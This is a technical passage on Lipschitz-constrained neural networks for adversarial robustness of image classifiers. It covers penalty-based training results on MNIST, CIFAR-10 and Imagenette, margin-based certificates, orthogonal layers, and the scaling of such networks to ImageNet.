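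They used L = 0.032, which is much less strict than it sounds. For small random noise in d dimensions, the average squared stretch is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian divided by d. If a network responds to only one direction, with slope s, its typical stretch on 784-pixel MNIST images is s/28, so a slope of about 0.9 would still meet the target on average. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, a slope of about 1.8 would. An attacker can perturb the image along that one steep direction, while random noise almost never lines up with it.

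They compared three classifiers on the embeddings: a linear softmax layer, a linear support vector machine, and a prototype classifier, which gives each input the label of the nearest of a few learned example images. Clean accuracy with the linear layer changed as follows.

| Dataset | Standard training | With the Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.24% | 98.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.97% | 76.31% |
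| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes at low resolution) | 73.20% | 65.19% |

The penalty lowered accuracy more on harder images. Khan and colleagues attribute the 8-point drop on Imagenette to slower convergence, since every network trained for the same 50 epochs.

On MNIST, the prototype classifier trained with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under 40-step PGD at an L∞ radius of 0.20, while every network trained without it had close to zero accuracy. With the penalty, the average L2 perturbation needed to change the classifier's prediction rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.194 with or without the penalty. With a softmax layer, the penalty gave some protection at small radii on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but very little at larger ones.

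At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the penalty's target for stretch. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, just under the target, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times the target. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness as empirical, not certified. They also warn that the attack in their early experiments mistakenly maximized a loss that included the Lipschitz penalty, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

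### Bounds that hold by design

If a global constraint fails because it is loose, one remedy is to use layers for which it is tight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network does too. If the highest output of such a network exceeds the next by m, no L2 perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the prediction. The bound includes √2 because a perturbation can raise one output while lowering the other. Checking this takes a single forward pass.

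The certificate is of little practical use on an ordinary trained network because the product of the layers' constants is far too large. Brau and colleagues note that even a better estimate of the network's constant wouldn't help much, because ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the data. The network needs both a known constant and training that rewards large margins.

Orthogonal weight matrices meet the first requirement. They preserve the length of every vector, so the norm of their product equals the product of their norms, however the layers are aligned.

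Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 restricts a network less than it seems to, because dividing any network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant meets the limit without changing a prediction. *LiST*, a paper on training such networks, notes that dividing the outputs by a temperature τ is the same as multiplying the Lipschitz constant by 1/τ (*LiST* (2026)). The limit matters because an unconstrained network can lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its outputs, while a network with a fixed constant can get a large margin on an example only if the decision boundary is far from it. The temperature then sets how large the margin can grow before further increases barely lower the loss. This is close to what Tanay and Griffin wanted from weight decay, except that here the scale of the whole network is fixed.

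These constraints have reduced accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that earlier networks of this kind often underfit even CIFAR-100 and did markedly worse on ImageNet. Most had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal. Most earlier methods trained ordinary matrices and converted them into orthogonal or nearly orthogonal ones. Their method updates orthogonal matrices directly with small rotations, which adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update, and corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per epoch.

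This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, and accuracy kept improving with size. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under any perturbation up to a given radius. It is never higher than the true robust accuracy. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than in earlier Lipschitz networks.
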